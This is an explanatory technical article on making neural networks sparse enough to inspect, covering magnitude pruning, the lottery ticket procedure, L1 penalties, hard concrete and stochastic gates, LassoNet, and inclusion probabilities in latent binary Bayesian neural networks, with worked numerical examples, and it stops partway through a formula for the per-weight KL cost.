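# Sparsifying neural networks into inspectable structures: pruning, inclusion probabilities and accuracy

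## What does it mean to make a network sparse, and how is the result judged?

A neural network computes an output from its inputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Making the network sparse means setting most of those weights to exactly zero, during or after training, which removes the corresponding connections from the calculation. Engineers do this mostly to save memory and computation. Some statisticians and interpretability researchers instead want a network with so few connections that a person could draw it on a page and see which inputs reach the output, and by what route. The value of such a drawing depends on how the method selects the connections it keeps, how much removing the others reduces accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities, and what a reader can learn about the model from the connections that remain.

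### From one node to a sparse network

In a feedforward network the nodes sit in layers and numbers flow one way. The first layer holds the inputs (statisticians say covariates), which are measured variables such as the brightness of a pixel or the level of a protein. Every later node takes the numbers in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. In notation close to that of Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, node $p$ in layer $j$ has the value

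$$a_p^{(j)} = o^{(j)}\left(w_{0,p}^{(j)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{k,p}^{(j)}\,a_k^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $a_k^{(j-1)}$ is the value of node $k$ in the previous layer, which has $K$ nodes; $w_{k,p}^{(j)}$ is the weight on the connection from $k$ to $p$; $w_{0,p}^{(j)}$ is the bias; and $o^{(j)}$ is the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

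A ReLU node with incoming values 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a bias of 1 computes the sum 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so it outputs 0. Deleting the second connection, by setting its weight to zero, raises the sum to 1 + 1 = 2, so the node outputs 2 instead. Changes like this are part of the reason people who prune a trained network usually train the remaining weights a little further.

The last layer outputs the prediction, which is a number or, in classification, a probability for each class. Training starts with arbitrary weights and makes small adjustments to them over many passes through examples with known answers. The adjustments are chosen to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are.

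A layer of $m$ nodes feeding a layer of $n$ nodes needs $m \times n$ weights, so the number of weights grows quickly as layers get larger. A toy network with four inputs, three hidden nodes and one output has 12 + 3 = 15 weights, not counting biases. If a method sets twelve of them to zero, the network's sparsity (the share of weights that are zero) is 80%, and its density (the share that are not) is 20%.

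Neither percentage identifies which three weights are left. That pattern of present and absent weights is the network's structure, and it determines which inputs can affect the prediction. If the three remaining weights run from inputs 1 and 2 into the first hidden node, and from there to the output, the network uses two inputs. If they run from input 1 to the first hidden node, from input 2 to the second, and from the third hidden node to the output, then no input reaches the output (Høyheim and colleagues say there is no active path) and the prediction is the same for everybody. Both networks are 80% sparse. The toy network has $2^{15}$ = 32,768 possible structures. For a network of 1,544 weights, which Høyheim and colleagues train on a made-up problem with only four inputs, the number of structures has 465 digits, which is too many for any method to try them all.

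### Cheaper is one goal, readable is another

Both reasons for removing parts of a network appear in Mozer and Smolensky's 1988 paper *Skeletonization*, which trimmed whole nodes from very small networks, partly to improve learning and partly so that a person could describe the network's behavior by a few rules. One task was to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, although two well-chosen features are enough. Ordinary training produced a network that used nearly all seven, because six of them correlate with the answer. Trimming the inputs to two left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would do so in 9.5% of runs. Mozer and Smolensky wrote that, for understanding, one might prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complicated one that is always right.

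Later work aimed more at shrinking models than at making them readable. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, surveyed more than 300 papers and concluded that sparsification could shrink models 10 to 100 times without significant loss of accuracy. They were much more cautious about readability. They noted that the early reports of more interpretable networks concerned models with tens to hundreds of parameters, and they left open whether the benefit would carry over to models with millions or billions.

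Fewer weights do not guarantee a faster network. If the zeros are scattered through the weight matrices (unstructured sparsity), the computer must store the position of each remaining weight and fetch values from all over memory. Graphics processors do this poorly because they are better suited to parallel work on orderly stretches of memory (*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, 2025). Xia, Lion and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* that a scheme with scattered zeros saved memory but made language models slower to run. They instead remove whole blocks of weights, which suits the hardware.

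A smaller network isn't necessarily easier to understand. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned an image classifier, ResNet-50, in steps and counted the units that respond to a concept people recognize, such as a texture or an object. Pruning never increased this count, which stayed level until about five sixths of the weights were gone and then fell along with accuracy.

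Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, measured how much of a network a reader would have to understand to follow a whole decision. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that still reproduces the model's decision on that class when every other node is frozen at its average value. In the original vision transformer (a type of image network), such a circuit contained 15% of the nodes, or roughly 11,000. After pruning to 70% and 90% sparsity and further training, the circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but their share of the nodes rose slightly, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. The size of that increase depends somewhat on how the unused nodes are frozen, but no setting Zhang tried made the circuits clearly smaller. This is because pruning of this kind removes connections throughout the network but leaves the nodes in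 place, so someone who wants to follow the decision still has to work out what each node does.

Making a network sparse can also make it easier to inspect while increasing the computation it needs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They began with fully dense networks and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, the resulting circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of ordinary models with a comparable loss, and the researchers could explain some of them node by node. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models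 of the same ability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a drawback of the approach.

The two studies do not establish that sparsity helps readability only when it is imposed during training, though this may be true, because Gao and colleagues count connections and Zhang counts nodes. If weights are counted instead, Zhang's pruned circuits also look simpler.

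### Prior, posterior and averaging

Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over values instead. Before seeing data, the modeler writes down a prior, $p(W)$, which states how plausible each setting $W$ of the weights is. The data $D$ then raise the plausibility of settings that predict them well and lower that of the others. The result is the posterior, given by Bayes' theorem:

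$$p(W \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid W)\,p(W)}{p(D)}$$

To predict a new case, one draws many settings of the weights from the posterior and averages their predictions. If three draws put the probability that a tumor is malignant at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, the averaged prediction is 0.80, and the spread among the draws indicates how uncertain that prediction is. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of any substantial size, so the draws come from an approximation.

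Sparse Bayesian methods place a prior on whether each weight is present as well as on its value. The posterior then gives each weight an inclusion probability, which is the probability that the weight is present given the data. This leaves two models to evaluate. The full model averages over structures as well as weight values and can use all the weights. The sparse model is the single reduced network left after pruning, and only it is small enough to fit on a page. The full model's good scores may not carry over to the sparse model.

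### Accuracy, NLL and ECE

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. With $n$ test cases, true classes $y_i$ and predicted classes $\hat{y}_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy ignores confidence: a correct call at 51% counts the same as a correct call at 99%.

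The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, looks at the probability $\hat{p}_i(y_i)$ that the model gave to the class that turned out to be true:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \hat{p}_i(y_i)$$

A lower NLL is better. A case contributes 0.11 if the model assigned the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it assigned 0.5, and 4.61 if it assigned 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can raise the average sharply. The NLL is also a strictly proper scoring rule, as *RCProb* (2026) notes, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

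Calibration is agreement between confidence and success. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the weather forecaster's version: of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70% should be rainy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the disagreement. One sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence (the probability of the predicted class), takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the share of cases in it:

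$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.8. The other forty have a mean confidence of 0.6, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The model is overconfident in the first bin by 0.1 and underconfident in the second by 0.05, so

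$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

If all 100 predictions go into one bin, though, the errors partly cancel. Overall confidence is 0.78 and overall accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.04. According to Pavlovic, sensitivity to the bins is among the most frequent complaints about the measure. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that the ECE tends to shrink as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration doesn't change. Comparisons are therefore safest between models scored on the same data with the same bins.

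A worse problem is that a useless model can have a perfect ECE. If 70% of the pictures in a collection show cats, a classifier that assigns every picture a 70% probability of showing a cat has an ECE of zero. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about any classifier that ignores its inputs and reports the overall class frequencies.

Something similar happens in the experiments of Høyheim and colleagues. On a simulated problem with curved relationships, a linear model was right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and had a median ECE of 0.024. A neural network with a penalty on its weights was right 99.3% of the time but had a worse ECE, 0.032. The NLL ranks the network first, with 0.049 against 0.689 for the linear model; always answering 50% would score 0.693. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) explains such reversals by splitting the expected NLL into a calibration error and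 a refinement error, which is the loss that would remain even if someone corrected every confidence level perfectly. Nearly all of the linear model's loss is refinement error, which the ECE does not measure.

### What kind of explanation a sparse network could offer

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as why the model called a particular tumor malignant, while a global explanation describes what the model uses across all cases. A diagram of a sparse network could serve as a global explanation, because an input with no path to the output cannot affect any prediction.

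Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some can be read directly from the model, such as the coefficients of a short linear regression. Others come from a separate procedure applied after training. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's outputs for cases near the one in question. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a payoff fairly among players.

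Høyheim and colleagues object that such tools use one approximation to explain another, and they propose building explanations into the network instead. The two approaches differ, but for a simple enough model they can give the same numbers. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that multiplying each input of a linear regression by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values. The chapter would also reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable", if it applies to anything, for the simplest models, such as very sparse linear regressions or very short decision trees, whereas a network with 99% of its weights removed may still have thousands left.

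Even a perfectly legible network directly describes only the model. Reading its structure as a finding about tumors or proteins requires assuming that the structure reflects how the data arose. Molnar's chapter raises a further difficulty called the Rashomon effect, in which several models can predict about equally well but invite different interpretations. Two sparse networks with the same accuracy might keep different inputs, and inspecting one would not reveal that the other exists.

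## How do pruning, penalties and gates choose which weights and inputs to keep?

Most methods for making a network sparse don't assign probabilities to its structure. Some delete small weights from a trained network, while others change the training so that weights or whole inputs drop to zero.

### Deleting the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning uses a trained weight's absolute value as a measure of its importance to the network. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) first trained a network as usual. They then deleted every weight whose absolute value fell below a threshold, set for each layer as a multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights. Finally, they trained the remaining weights further, starting from their existing values. In a layer with weights 0.80, −0.50, 0.10 and −0.05, a threshold of 0.2 would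 keep 0.80 and −0.50.

Pruning and retraining cut the number of weights in AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million to 6.7 million while the error rate stayed at 42.8%. Without retraining, Han and colleagues could delete only about half the connections before accuracy suffered. Pruning in several rounds, with retraining after each, raised the reduction from 5 times to 9 times. However, retraining the pruned AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for training the original.

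In a smaller network that classified handwritten digits, most of the surviving first-layer weights came from pixels near the center of the image, where the digits are. So even a crude rule like removing the smallest weights can roughly show which inputs a network uses. But the size of a weight also depends on the units of its input. If a length is recorded in millimeters instead of meters, a weight 1,000 times smaller has the same effect. Older methods such as Optimal Brain Damage (1990) instead used second derivatives to estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight were removed, which takes more computation.

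Magnitude pruning is a crude rule, but it has held up well. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, ran more than 4,000 experiments on a translation model and an image classifier. They pruned gradually during training and let deleted weights return if later updates made them large enough. Magnitude pruning generally matched or beat two more elaborate methods, although variational dropout, one of the two, did better on the image classifier at the highest sparsities. Gao and colleagues used magnitude pruning for their sparse language models in 2025.

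Recent refinements are mostly for cases where retraining would take too much compute. Some rank weights by the activity that flows through them as well as by their size. Others decide how much to remove from each layer. ERK bases this on the layer's shape, and LAMP rescales the magnitudes layer by layer before ranking them. In *Relative Repairability*, Zhan, He and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules on a network that sorts small images into 100 classes. They did not retrain the network, but made a light repair by rescaling the signals inside it. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was 15.4% with a single ranking of all weights by size and 38.5% with ERK. At 97.5% sparsity, every rule left accuracy close to chance. At least without retraining, the number of weights left is therefore a poor guide to whether the right ones were kept.

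### The lottery ticket procedure

If a pruned network works so well, one might ask why anyone trains the large one first. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network with random starting weights already contains a small subnetwork that could match its accuracy if trained alone, in no more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket and looked for it as follows:

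1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a share of the weights, smallest first.
4. Reset each remaining weight to its saved starting value, and train again.

The iterative version repeats the last three steps. For their digit classifier, Frankle and Carbin removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round (10% in the output layer), which left about 51% of the weights after three rounds and 21% after seven.

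With 21% of its 266,000 weights, the digit classifier reached its best validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Its test accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, more than 0.3 percentage points above the original, and returned to the original level at 3.6%. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same structure but drew new random starting values, the network with 21% of the weights took about 2.5 times as long to reach its best validation loss as it had with its original starting values, and was half a percentage point less accurate. They concluded that the structure alone can't explain why a winning ticket does well.

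The surviving pattern suits one particular set of random starting values, which makes it a little harder to interpret. Part of it may reflect those values rather than the problem the network is solving.

The result was also harder to obtain in larger models. When Gale and colleagues repeated the experiment on their translation model and image classifier, the sparse structures trained from the start did not match models pruned during training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency, scalability and the lack of an agreed experimental setup as open problems. *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows* (Skaaret-Lund, Storvik and Hubin, 2023) describes a 2020 refinement that avoids the repeated rounds by deleting small weights during training and using gradients to choose where to add new connections.

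### Penalizing the size of weights

One can penalize weights during training instead of deleting them afterwards. The L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Robert Tibshirani introduced it for linear regression in 1996 under the name Lasso.

The effect is easiest to see for one weight. Suppose its best value without a penalty is $v$, and the loss rises by $\frac{1}{2}(w-v)^2$ as the weight $w$ moves away from $v$. Adding the penalty gives $\frac{1}{2}(w-v)^2 + \lambda|w|$, and the value that minimizes this sum is

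$$S_\lambda(v) = \text{sign}(v)\cdot\max\{|v| - \lambda,\ 0\}$$

This operation is called soft thresholding. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it reduces a weight of 0.30 to 0.20 and a weight of 0.05 to 0. The penalty therefore removes the smaller weight, but it also shrinks the larger one by a third. A penalty on squared weights (L2, or weight decay) shrinks both weights without ever bringing either to zero. With $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ in place of $\lambda|w|$, they become about 0.27 and 0.045.

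In a real network the L1 penalty usually doesn't produce exact zeros either, because ordinary gradient descent doesn't perform soft thresholding, and its steps can overshoot zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty moves a weight by 0.001 toward zero at each step, so a weight of 0.0004 jumps to −0.0006, then back to 0.0004, and so on. Yamada and colleagues (2018) note in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* that people who train this way have to apply a threshold afterwards.

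Høyheim and colleagues did this for their baseline L1 network, deleting every weight smaller than 0.005 in absolute value in all their experiments. They explain that an L1 network has no inclusion probabilities, so only a threshold close to zero can identify its active paths. The 0.005 threshold is a convention, and it has the same problem with units as magnitude pruning. It deletes a weight of 0.004 whether the input ranges up to 10, where the weight can add 0.04 to a node's sum, or lies between 0 and 1, where it can add at most 0.004.

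On a simulated problem where the answer depended on the sum of two inputs, the L1 network typically kept 8 of its 1,544 weights. ISLaB, the Bayesian method that Høyheim and colleagues propose, kept 2, which is all the problem requires. Both had an accuracy of 99.9%. On their curved problem with uncorrelated inputs, the L1 network kept fewer weights than two variants of ISLaB (a median of 31.5, compared with 45 and 70.5) but was slightly less accurate.

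### Counting weights with random gates

A penalty on the number of nonzero weights (the L0 penalty) would avoid the shrinkage, since it is the same for a weight of 0.3 as for a weight of 3. But the count is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this by making the count random and penalizing its average. They write each weight as $w_j = \tilde{w}_j z_j$, where $\tilde{w}_j$ is an ordinary trainable number and $z_j$ is a gate between 0 and 1. During training, the computer draws a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 for each gate and calculates

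$$s_j = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log u_j - \log(1-u_j) + \phi_j}{\beta}\right)$$

$$z_j = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ s_j(r-\ell)+\ell)\bigr)$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any number into one strictly between 0 and 1. The second line stretches that range to run from $\ell = -0.1$ to $r = 1.1$, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so the gate can be exactly closed or exactly open. The constant $\beta$ is 2/3. The network learns a number $\phi_j$ for each gate, and a higher $\phi_j$ makes the gate open more often. With $\phi_j = 0$, a draw of $u_j = 0.1$ closes the gate completely, and a draw of 0.6 sets it to 0.68. Louizos and colleagues call this a hard concrete gate.

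The probability that the gate is not zero has a simple formula:

$$P(z_j \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\phi_j - \beta\log\frac{-\ell}{r}\right)$$

For $\phi_j = 0$ it is 0.83. Training then minimizes the usual loss, calculated with the random gates in place, plus $\lambda$ times the expected number of nonzero gates:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\bigl(h(x_i;\ \tilde{w}\odot z),\ y_i\bigr) + \lambda\sum_j P(z_j \neq 0)$$

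$h$ is the network, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss on example $i$ of $N$, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own gate. Both parts change smoothly enough with $\phi_j$ for gradient descent to work.

One gate can also control a group of weights. In an experiment on digit images, Louizos and colleagues gave each node, including each of the 784 input pixels, one gate for all its outgoing weights. The trained network kept 219 pixels, 214 of 300 nodes in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, with an error of 1.4%. When they set the penalty separately for each layer, the network kept 266 pixels but only 88 and 33 hidden nodes, with an error of 1.8%. So the number of inputs that appear to matter depends partly on how researchers distribute the penalty across layers.

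$P(z_j \neq 0)$ is related to the probability that weight $j$ is needed, but the two are not the same. In an appendix, Louizos and colleagues derive their loss by simplifying a Bayesian calculation with a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero. The simplification drops the term that compares the gate probabilities with that prior. They say that anyone interested in the uncertainty of the gates should keep this term.

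Suppose each gate is either 0 or 1, with probability $\pi_j$ of being 1. If everything else stays fixed, the expected loss is linear in $\pi_j$, so it is lowest when $\pi_j$ is 0 or 1. Training therefore pushes $\pi_j$ toward one of these values even when the evidence for it is weak, whereas a Bayesian calculation can leave the probability at 0.6.

The final cut doesn't use a gate's probability of being nonzero as the probability that its weight is needed either. After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the randomness by replacing $s_j$ with $\text{sigmoid}(\phi_j)$. With their settings, this closes a gate only if its probability of being nonzero is about 0.31 or less. A weight whose gate is open in 40% of draws stays in the network, but is multiplied by only 0.04.

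Gale and colleagues point out that this mismatch between training and use can make a model look sparse in training when the final network is not. For example, a weight that is zero in 10% of training draws will be present in the final network. L0 gates worked well on their translation model at low and moderate sparsity. On the image classifier ResNet-50, however, hundreds of attempts gave either full accuracy with nothing removed or a sparse network that did little better than guessing.

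Researchers still use hard concrete gates for smaller models. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies them to networks that predict how materials respond to forces, where a compact model is easier to interpret. The gates are random only in the first training pass and follow a fixed formula afterwards, which makes them even harder to interpret as probabilities.

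### Choosing inputs directly

Removing 95% of a network's weights can still leave every input in use, so putting the gates or the penalty on the inputs makes more sense when the aim is to find out which proteins or genes matter.

Yamada and colleagues multiply each input $x_d$ by a stochastic gate,

$$z_d = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ \mu_d + \varepsilon_d)\bigr)$$

where $\mu_d$ is learned and $\varepsilon_d$ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. The gate is above zero with probability $\Phi(\mu_d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the loss includes $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities. Every $\mu_d$ starts at 0.5, so each gate is initially open with probability 0.84. After training, one drops the noise and keeps the inputs whose gates remain above zero. If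 the signal in the data is weak, Yamada and colleagues suggest stopping early and using a cut-off such as 0.5, so thresholds return here too.

Besides making the penalty smooth, the noise lets training recover useful inputs whose gates closed early. An input gets no gradient while its gate is closed, so without noise it could never return. The noise occasionally opens the gate by chance, and training can then keep the input if it is useful.

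One of their tests used METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset with 221 variables, mostly gene measurements. They scored survival predictions by the concordance index, which measures how well the predicted order of survival times matches the real one. Their network selected 2 variables and scored 0.633, averaged over five splits of the data. A similar network with all 221 scored 0.612, and a linear survival model with an L1 penalty kept 44 variables and scored 0.580. This is good evidence that two variables can be enough for prediction, though it doesn't show that the other 219 are unrelated to survival.

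Yamada and colleagues chose normal noise because hard concrete gates, whose noise has heavier tails, selected less consistent sets of inputs. They trained networks to tell 3s from 8s using about six pixels, with 20 random starts for each type of gate. The accuracies were close, at 92.4% and 91.7%, but the pixels selected by the hard concrete gates varied noticeably between runs.

Later work has adapted the idea. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) lets the selected inputs vary with context, and lists the need to tune the penalty as a limitation. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for survival analysis, uses the same gates for all patients in a training batch, so it selects inputs for the population rather than for each patient.

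LassoNet brings the L1 penalty to inputs without random gates. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a direct linear connection from every input to the output, alongside an ordinary network. If $\theta_j$ is the direct weight of input $j$ and $W^{(1)}_{jk}$ is its weight into node $k$ of the first hidden layer, training minimizes

$$L(\theta, W) + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |W^{(1)}_{jk}| \leq M|\theta_j| \ \text{ for all } j, k$$

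Under this constraint, with the default $M = 10$, an input with a direct weight of 0.02 can have first-layer weights of at most 0.2. If its direct weight is zero, all its first-layer weights must also be zero, which removes the input from the network. Setting $M = 0$ gives the ordinary Lasso, and a very large $M$ gives an ordinary, almost unrestricted network.

LassoNet starts training with all inputs and raises $\lambda$ in small steps until none are left, which produces a series of networks with fewer and fewer inputs. After each gradient step, a version of soft thresholding adjusts the direct and first-layer weights together and sets some of them to exactly zero, so LassoNet needs no cut-off like 0.005. The surviving weights are still too small, so Lemhadri and colleagues recommend retraining on the selected inputs if prediction is the goal.

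The constraint favors inputs with a direct linear effect. If an input matters only in combination with another, LassoNet must still give it a nonzero direct weight, which is penalized, before the hidden layers can use it. Lemhadri and colleagues reply that the network can still use such inputs with a reasonable choice of $M$, since a moderate direct weight then permits large first-layer weights.

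The LassoNet paper tested its feature selection on the Boston housing data by adding 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real variables. Test error was lowest with 13 inputs, of which 12 were real variables and one was noise. On a speech dataset with 617 inputs, a network retrained on the 50 that LassoNet selected had an accuracy of 88.5%. This was the highest among the four selection methods tested, but a network with all the inputs reached 95.3%.

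### How sure is a deletion?

When a pruned network predicts well, the remaining weights are evidently sufficient, but this doesn't show that each deleted weight was unnecessary. If two inputs are copies of each other, a network can lose either one but not both, and the data give no reason to keep one over the other. The L1 penalty doesn't settle the choice either, because it is the same for one weight of 0.30 as for two of 0.15. When weight is spread across copies in this way, a threshold can remove an input's entire contribution. For example, ten copies of an input, each with a weight of 0.004, act together like a single weight of 0.04, but a cut-off of 0.005 deletes all ten.

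The methods also don't show when a decision was close. A weight of 0.0051 is drawn in the diagram just like a weight of 2, even though one of 0.0049 is removed. Lemhadri and colleagues acknowledge that LassoNet provides no p-values or other measure of statistical significance, and they advise checking its selections with hypothesis tests or knowledge of the subject. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues describe magnitude pruning and its lottery ticket variants as heuristics without a solid theoretical foundation, and instead estimate an inclusion probability for each weight.

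## What is an inclusion probability, and how does a network learn one?

The inclusion probability of a weight, meaning the probability that it is present given the data, is an idea from regression, where statisticians use it to decide which variables belong in a model. Suppose a model has two weights that can each be present or absent, and that the data leave the four possible structures with these probabilities:

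| Weights present | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.50 |
| Second only | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.10 |

The first weight's inclusion probability is the total probability of the structures that contain it, 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. The second weight's is 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45. Hubin and Storvik (2019), in *Combining model and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended this calculation to networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, which have too many possible structures to list in a table. Their model later became known as the latent binary Bayesian neural network (LBBNN). "Latent" means that the on/off variables never appear in the data, so training has to infer them.

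### An on/off variable for every weight

An LBBNN multiplies each weight $w_k$ by a variable $\gamma_k$ that is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). Without the layer indices, the formula for a node's value then becomes

$$a = o\left(w_0 + \sum_k \gamma_k\, a_k\, w_k\right)$$

The original model could switch the bias $w_0$ off too, but Høyheim and colleagues always keep it.

The prior for each weight has two parts:

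$$\gamma_k \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\psi), \qquad p(w_k \mid \gamma_k) = \gamma_k\,\mathcal{N}(w_k;\, 0, \tau^2) + (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_0(w_k)$$

Each weight is on with probability $\psi$, the prior inclusion probability. If it is on, its value comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, called the slab. If it is off, its value is exactly zero, which is called the spike and written $\delta_0$. With $\psi = 0.01$, the prior odds against any one weight being on are 99 to 1, so we would expect about 15 weights to be on in a network of 1,544 before seeing any data.

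The modeler has to choose $\psi$ and $\tau$ or find a way to estimate them. In 2019 Hubin and Storvik used $\psi = e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, which imitates the penalty per parameter in AIC, a standard criterion for comparing statistical models. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues used 0.10 for their image classifiers. Hubin and Storvik (2023), in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks under Model and Parameter Uncertainty*, put prior distributions on $\psi$ and $\tau^2$ and tuned these on the training data during at most the first 20 passes.

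Other researchers attach the on/off variable to a whole node, because deleting nodes saves more computation than deleting scattered weights. *Spike-and-slab shrinkage priors for structurally sparse Bayesian neural networks* (2023) and *Neural Feature Governance* (2026) both do this, and the latter estimates an inclusion probability for each neuron. Theoretical results on how quickly the exact posterior converges to the true function under a spike-and-slab prior require strong conditions. For example, the spike-and-slab result in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) requires the modeler to set the network's size according to the smoothness of the true function, which is rarely known.

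### Why nobody can compute the posterior

Write $\Gamma$ for a complete structure, meaning one setting of all the on/off variables. By Bayes' theorem its posterior probability is

$$p(\Gamma \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \Gamma)\,p(\Gamma)}{\sum_{\Gamma'} p(D \mid \Gamma')\,p(\Gamma')}, \qquad p(D \mid \Gamma) = \int p(D \mid W, \Gamma)\,p(W \mid \Gamma)\,dW$$

and the inclusion probability of weight $k$ is the sum of $p(\Gamma \mid D)$ over all structures in which $\gamma_k = 1$.

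There are two obstacles to computing this. The integral measures how well a structure predicts the data, averaged over all the values its weights could take, and it has no closed form for a neural network. Even if it did, the sum in the denominator would have $2^q$ terms, one for each possible structure of a network with $q$ weights.

The traditional way to avoid computing such sums is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples the possibilities in proportion to their posterior probability. It is slow in large networks, and its efficient versions use gradients, which a prior with a spike doesn't have. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sampler that handles the spike, but LBBNNs use a faster approximation.

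### Replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution

Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimization. One picks a family of simple distributions, and then searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The LBBNN's family treats every weight as independent of the others:

$$q(w_k, \gamma_k = 1) = \alpha_k\,\mathcal{N}(w_k;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2), \qquad q(\gamma_k = 0) = 1 - \alpha_k$$

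The network learns three numbers for each weight: the probability $\alpha_k$ that the weight is present, and its mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ if it is. A Bayesian network without on/off variables typically learns only the mean and standard deviation. Papers on LBBNNs report the learned $\alpha_k$ as the inclusion probability, although it only approximates the posterior inclusion probability.

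The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. One can't calculate the divergence from $q$ to the posterior directly, since the posterior is unknown, but it satisfies the identity

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid W, \Gamma)] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(W,\Gamma)\,\|\,p(W,\Gamma)\bigr)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \text{KL}\bigl(q(W,\Gamma)\,\|\,p(W,\Gamma \mid D)\bigr)$$

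The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the sum of the first two terms on the right, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), lowers the last term by the same amount. Training maximizes the ELBO, which is the average fit to the data when the weights come from $q$, minus the distance between $q$ and the prior. Both of these quantities are tractable.

### What a weight costs

Because the weights are independent in both $q$ and the prior, the distance from the prior is a sum with one term per weight. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues give the formula, which for a prior mean of zero is

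$$\text{KL}_k = \alpha_k\left(\log\frac{\tau}{\sigma_k} + \log\frac{\alpha_k}{\psi} - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2}{2\tau^2}\right) + (1-\alpha_k)\log\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1-\psi}$$

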